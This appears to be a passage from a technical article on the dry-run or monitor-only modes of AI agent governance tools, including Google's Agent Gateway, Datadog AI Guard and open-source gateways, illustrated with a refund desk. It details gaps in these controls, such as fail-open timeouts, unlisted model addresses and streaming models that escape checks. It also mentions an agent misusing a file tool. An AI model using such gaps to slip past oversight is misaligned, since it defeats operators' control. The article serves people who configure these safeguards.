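With enforcement on, the agent requested the list of tools and then tried to use the forbidden one. So this gateway apparently doesn't hide forbidden tools from the list, at least when a rule is written this way. That removes one reason a monitor-only log can differ from what happens under enforcement.

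The Peru and Slovakia question is a good test of the switch to enforcement because it should fail once the rules are enforced. Another Google tutorial has no such test. It gives every agent in the project access to every registered destination, switches to enforcement and has the reader ask for a disc jockey's credit card number. The requests go through because the rule covers where an agent may connect, not what it may ask for. The reader then checks that the gateway hasn't blocked anything, but a gateway still in dry-run mode would also pass that check.

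### A second setting that changes with the mode

The tutorial moves to enforcement by creating a second configuration for IAP and pointing the gateway at it. Apart from the name, the two configurations differ as follows:

```diff
 service: iap.googleapis.com
-failOpen: true
+failOpen: false
 timeout: 1s
 metadata:
-  iamEnforcementMode: "DRY_RUN"
   iapPolicyVersion: "V1"
```

The lower change ends the dry run. The upper one, which is easy to overlook, switches `failOpen` from `true` to `false`. This setting controls what happens to a call when IAP is unavailable or takes longer than the one-second limit. With `true`, the call goes ahead unchecked, and with `false`, the gateway stops it. A slow response from IAP therefore doesn't stop a call during the trial, but afterwards it blocks even a legitimate one, though no rule has changed. If IAP timed out on one call in 10,000, a desk that makes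 100,000 calls a month would see about ten failures that were not among the would-be blocks recorded in the dry run.

Google's other examples combine these settings differently. The setup guide uses `failOpen: false` for both the dry run and enforcement. This keeps the two comparable, but an IAP outage could presumably stop calls even during the dry run, which is supposed to let everything through. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows a configuration with no dry-run setting and `failOpen: true`, so the gateway would let calls through unchecked during an outage. For a tool that pays out money, `false` is the safer choice under enforcement. A team that chooses it should count timeouts during the trial and add them to its estimate of blocked work.

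Google's pages also use two names for the enforcing mode, `ENFORCE` and `ENFORCED`. The console writes `ENFORCED` when somebody creates a gateway but deletes the field when somebody updates one, and the tutorial omits the field. To confirm that a gateway is enforcing its rules, operators can check that `DRY_RUN` is absent from the configuration, but deliberately making a forbidden call is still the best check.

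### Trying out one new access rule

Google advises customers to put new or modified access rules in dry-run mode first, so that they don't block active traffic. But the dry-run setting is part of the connection between the gateway and IAP, so it covers all the access rules that IAP evaluates for that gateway. Google's guides to these rules don't describe a way to dry-run a single rule. A customer with ten enforced rules on a production gateway who followed this advice for an eleventh would stop enforcing the other ten.

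To test a rule with a second gateway in dry-run mode, the shop would also need to put that gateway in a separate project with its own copy of the rules. Google attaches the newer version of its access rules to the project that contains the gateways, so if both gateways were in the same project, the rule under test would apply at the enforcing gateway too.

Google suggests running the trial in a staging environment, which protects production but tests the rules on made-up tasks. Such a trial can reveal that the rules omit the language model's address, but it is much less likely to include a task like issuing a supplier credit at month-end.

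The single switch also affects rollback. The tutorial keeps the old dry-run configuration, so an operator can quickly roll back by pointing the gateway at it again, but this suspends every access rule at once. To stop one faulty rule while still enforcing the others, the operator has to edit or delete it. With AgentCore, the operator can instead return that rule to log-only mode.

Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Agent Gateway connectivity* recommends temporarily returning to dry-run mode when an agent can't start because the gateway blocks a service it needs. The agent can then start, and the log shows all the missing permissions together, but every other agent behind the gateway is unprotected in the meantime. The page also suggests searching the enforced log for blocked addresses. This may take several rounds, since an agent that stops at the first blocked service never contacts the next one,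 but it is the better choice if one of the other agents can issue refunds.

### Google's rules in plain English

Google's plain-English rules, called semantic governance policies, can express things that its access rules can't. In one of Google's examples, a shipping agent must use UPS for shipments within the USA and DHL for those within the EU. The refund desk could write "Never refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval." A rule can apply to all of an agent's tools or only some.

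The engine checks a tool call earlier than an access rule does. When the agent's language model proposes a call, the gateway sends the exchange to the engine, where a model evaluates the proposal before the agent acts on it. The dry-run setting, `sgpEnforcementMode: DRY_RUN`, is independent of the setting for access rules, so a team can keep enforcing its access rules while it tests the plain-English ones.

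During a dry run, the engine logs a verdict and a written reason for each tool. Google's sample entry happens to concern a refund. Cut down, it reads:

```json
{
  "verdict": "ALLOW",
  "token_usage": 1859,
  "evaluations": [{
    "toolName": "process_refund",
    "verdict": "ALLOW",
    "rationale": "The action is aligned with the user's request ..."
  }]
}
```

The written reason lets labellers see whether the engine misread the rule or the customer's request. But it is a model's account of its own verdict, so it doesn't prove why the engine decided as it did. At the sample's 1,859 tokens per evaluation, 100,000 evaluations a month would use about 186 million tokens, even in a dry run.

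The reason in the sample refers to the user's request because, by default, the engine checks whether a call matches that request as well as whether it complies with the rules. Customers may not expect this second check, which can deny a call that breaks no rule, even for an agent that has no rules at all. For example, if a shopper writes that her coffee machine is broken and asks what the shop can do, an agent that goes straight to a refund might fail the second check because she never asked for one.

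A trial that doesn't separate these two causes could lead the shop to rewrite a good rule. Google's log can record which checks applied, but only if someone has explicitly set the option that controls the second check, so it makes sense to set it to `ENABLED` before the trial, even though that is the default. The log then marks calls to which no rule applied as `INTENT_ONLY`, and only the second check can have denied those. For other denials, someone has to read the reasons. If the shop plans to enforce its rules without the second check, it should turn that check off for the trial too.

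A would-be block in this log isn't a decision flip if an access rule denies the same call a moment later. The team has to compare the two logs to find these cases.

The engine produces no verdicts for some agents. It doesn't support models that stream their replies, and it checks only requests whose web addresses match a list in the gateway's configuration. If a developer moves the agent to a model provider whose address isn't on the list, the engine stops reporting would-be blocks. Google's troubleshooting advice covers this case, and a team should rule it out before treating a week without would-be blocks as a good sign.

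### Datadog AI Guard

AI Guard works through the tracing library that Datadog's customers already use to monitor their applications, and needs no gateway. It supports Python, Ruby, JavaScript and Java. A team that has the library in place can easily start a trial, but AI Guard checks only applications that run the library or a custom integration.

A language model evaluates each tool call by its purpose, arguments, output and relationship to earlier steps in the conversation. Bordeau and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns a harmless file helper into a command for deleting core directories. They recommend starting in monitor-only mode to observe the agent, adjust the policies and review false positives. They recommend turning on blocking once the team is confident.

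The switch for blocking covers one service in one environment, which makes it convenient to enforce in stages. At the refund desk, the shop could block unsafe calls from an internal reporting agent used by employees while the customer-service agent stays in monitor-only mode. The switch doesn't help to test one kind of judgement separately, such as detecting data theft, because the announcement doesn't describe a switch for each kind.

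AI Guard's interface labels every interaction as safe, unsafe or blocked. If a call labeled unsafe ran in monitor-only mode, the same call would be stopped and labeled blocked under enforcement. Tags on each decision give the reason, such as `data-exfiltration` or `indirect-prompt-injection`. If most of the mistakes share a tag, the team can start with those. AI Guard also charts how long its evaluations take, so the team can measure the delay before turning on enforcement.

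AI Guard can also block a named tool outright, even if the model considers the call safe. The monitor-only log may understate the effect of such a ban. During a trial, the model would presumably classify legitimate calls to that tool as safe, so the team would see no would-be blocks for them. To find out how much work the ban would stop, the team would need to count all calls to the tool, not only the unsafe ones.

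The Playground feature shows the verdict and tags AI Guard would give a typed input, with a probability for each tag. It is useful for testing a single suspicious message. The announcement doesn't describe a way to run a month of recorded calls through it, so it isn't a replay in the sense used for rules.

### Open-source tools

With an open-source tool, a team can read the code to see what monitor-only mode does. AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode* describes a gateway that evaluates every rule and records every decision it would have made, without enforcing any of them. The free version includes this feature, and a one-line change turns on enforcement. The agent uses real tools during a trial, despite the name "sandbox".

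Monitor-only mode is called "log-only" in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and "observe" in Edictum, which Cartagena and Teixeira used for the rules in the GAP benchmark.

The library ai-tool-guard offers both replay and stubbed runs. Google or Datadog customers could use it to fill the gap left by those products, but they would have to write each rule a second time in another format, and testing the copy would reveal little about mistakes in the original. If the shop's Google rule is written in English as "more than $500" and the copy is `amount >= 500`, the replay would report blocks at exactly $500 that the live engine might never produce.

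### Text screening and ordinary logs

Several products have a logging mode that tests rules on tool calls only partly or not at all. Model Armor, Google's content filter, looks for malicious instructions, sensitive data and harmful content. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes one mode that blocks or redacts such content and another that only inspects and logs it. The integration became generally available on 24 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

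Agent Gateway can send messages between agents and tool servers to Model Armor, which could detect a card number in the note attached to a refund. But Model Armor checks only the text, so it wouldn't flag a $4,000 refund with a polite note. A month of inspection without a violation therefore doesn't show how a refund limit would work.

A separate project with a very similar name, agentgateway, can use the same filter. Its *Google Model Armor* describes how the project applies Google's templates to users' prompts and the model's responses. A trial of that filter would measure how often it flags prompts or responses. A team that wants to know whether an agent may call `process_refund` needs a different kind of rule.

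A single report can combine these results. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* refers to a consolidated "would have been blocked" report covering access rules, plain-English rules, Model Armor and VPC Service Controls (Google's restrictions on moving data out of a protected network). Google Cloud recommends generating it before switching to enforcement. The combined total is a good starting point because a blocked refund affects the customer the same way whichever control blocked it. Before using the total, the team should check whether it counts a call twice when two controls would have blocked it. The team should also separate the results by control, because a false positive in a content filter and one in an access rule need different fixes.

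A log of enforced decisions can also be mistaken for a trial. Agent Gateway records a 403 status for each request it refuses, and AI Guard marks calls as blocked. These entries record what the current rules did and include no results from draft rules, so they don't show that the product has a monitor-only mode. To check for one, a buyer can ask the vendor for a log entry of a call that ran even though a rule would have denied it.

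### What the documentation leaves out

Neither Datadog's announcement nor Google's tutorials and policy guides give a false-positive rate measured on customers' traffic. Bordeau and colleagues mention reviewing false positives but don't say how many a customer should expect. The vendors may have such figures. A buyer can ask for them, along with the number of calls they are based on and who judged which denials were mistakes.

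The same pages don't describe a count of the workflows that a rule would interrupt. AI Guard comes closest because it links its evaluations to the application's traces, so a team could get the number by grouping the unsafe calls by trace. Google's sample entry for plain-English rules contains a verdict, a reason and a token count, but no session identifier or arguments. Google can also export a trace of each evaluation, which may provide the missing information, but the team would have to join the two records itself.

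Google's and Datadog's pages also leave out whether a rule would change a decision from allowed to denied or from denied to allowed. This does little harm in a first trial, because nothing is enforced yet and every would-be block is a call that would change from allowed to denied. It matters more when a shop wants to loosen a rule already in force. Suppose the desk wants to let agents refund up to $800 instead of $500. It needs to know how many refunds between $500 and $800 the current rule denies and the new one would allow. A list of would-be blocks doesn't show this, and switching the whole set of rules to dry run would let agents pay out every other forbidden refund as well.

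The advice on when to stop a trial is vague. In its guides, Google tells customers to switch to enforcement when they are satisfied that the rules work correctly. Datadog, in its announcement, tells them to switch when they are confident. AI Agent Assembly suggests a trial of a few days. None of the three appears to offer evidence for its advice.
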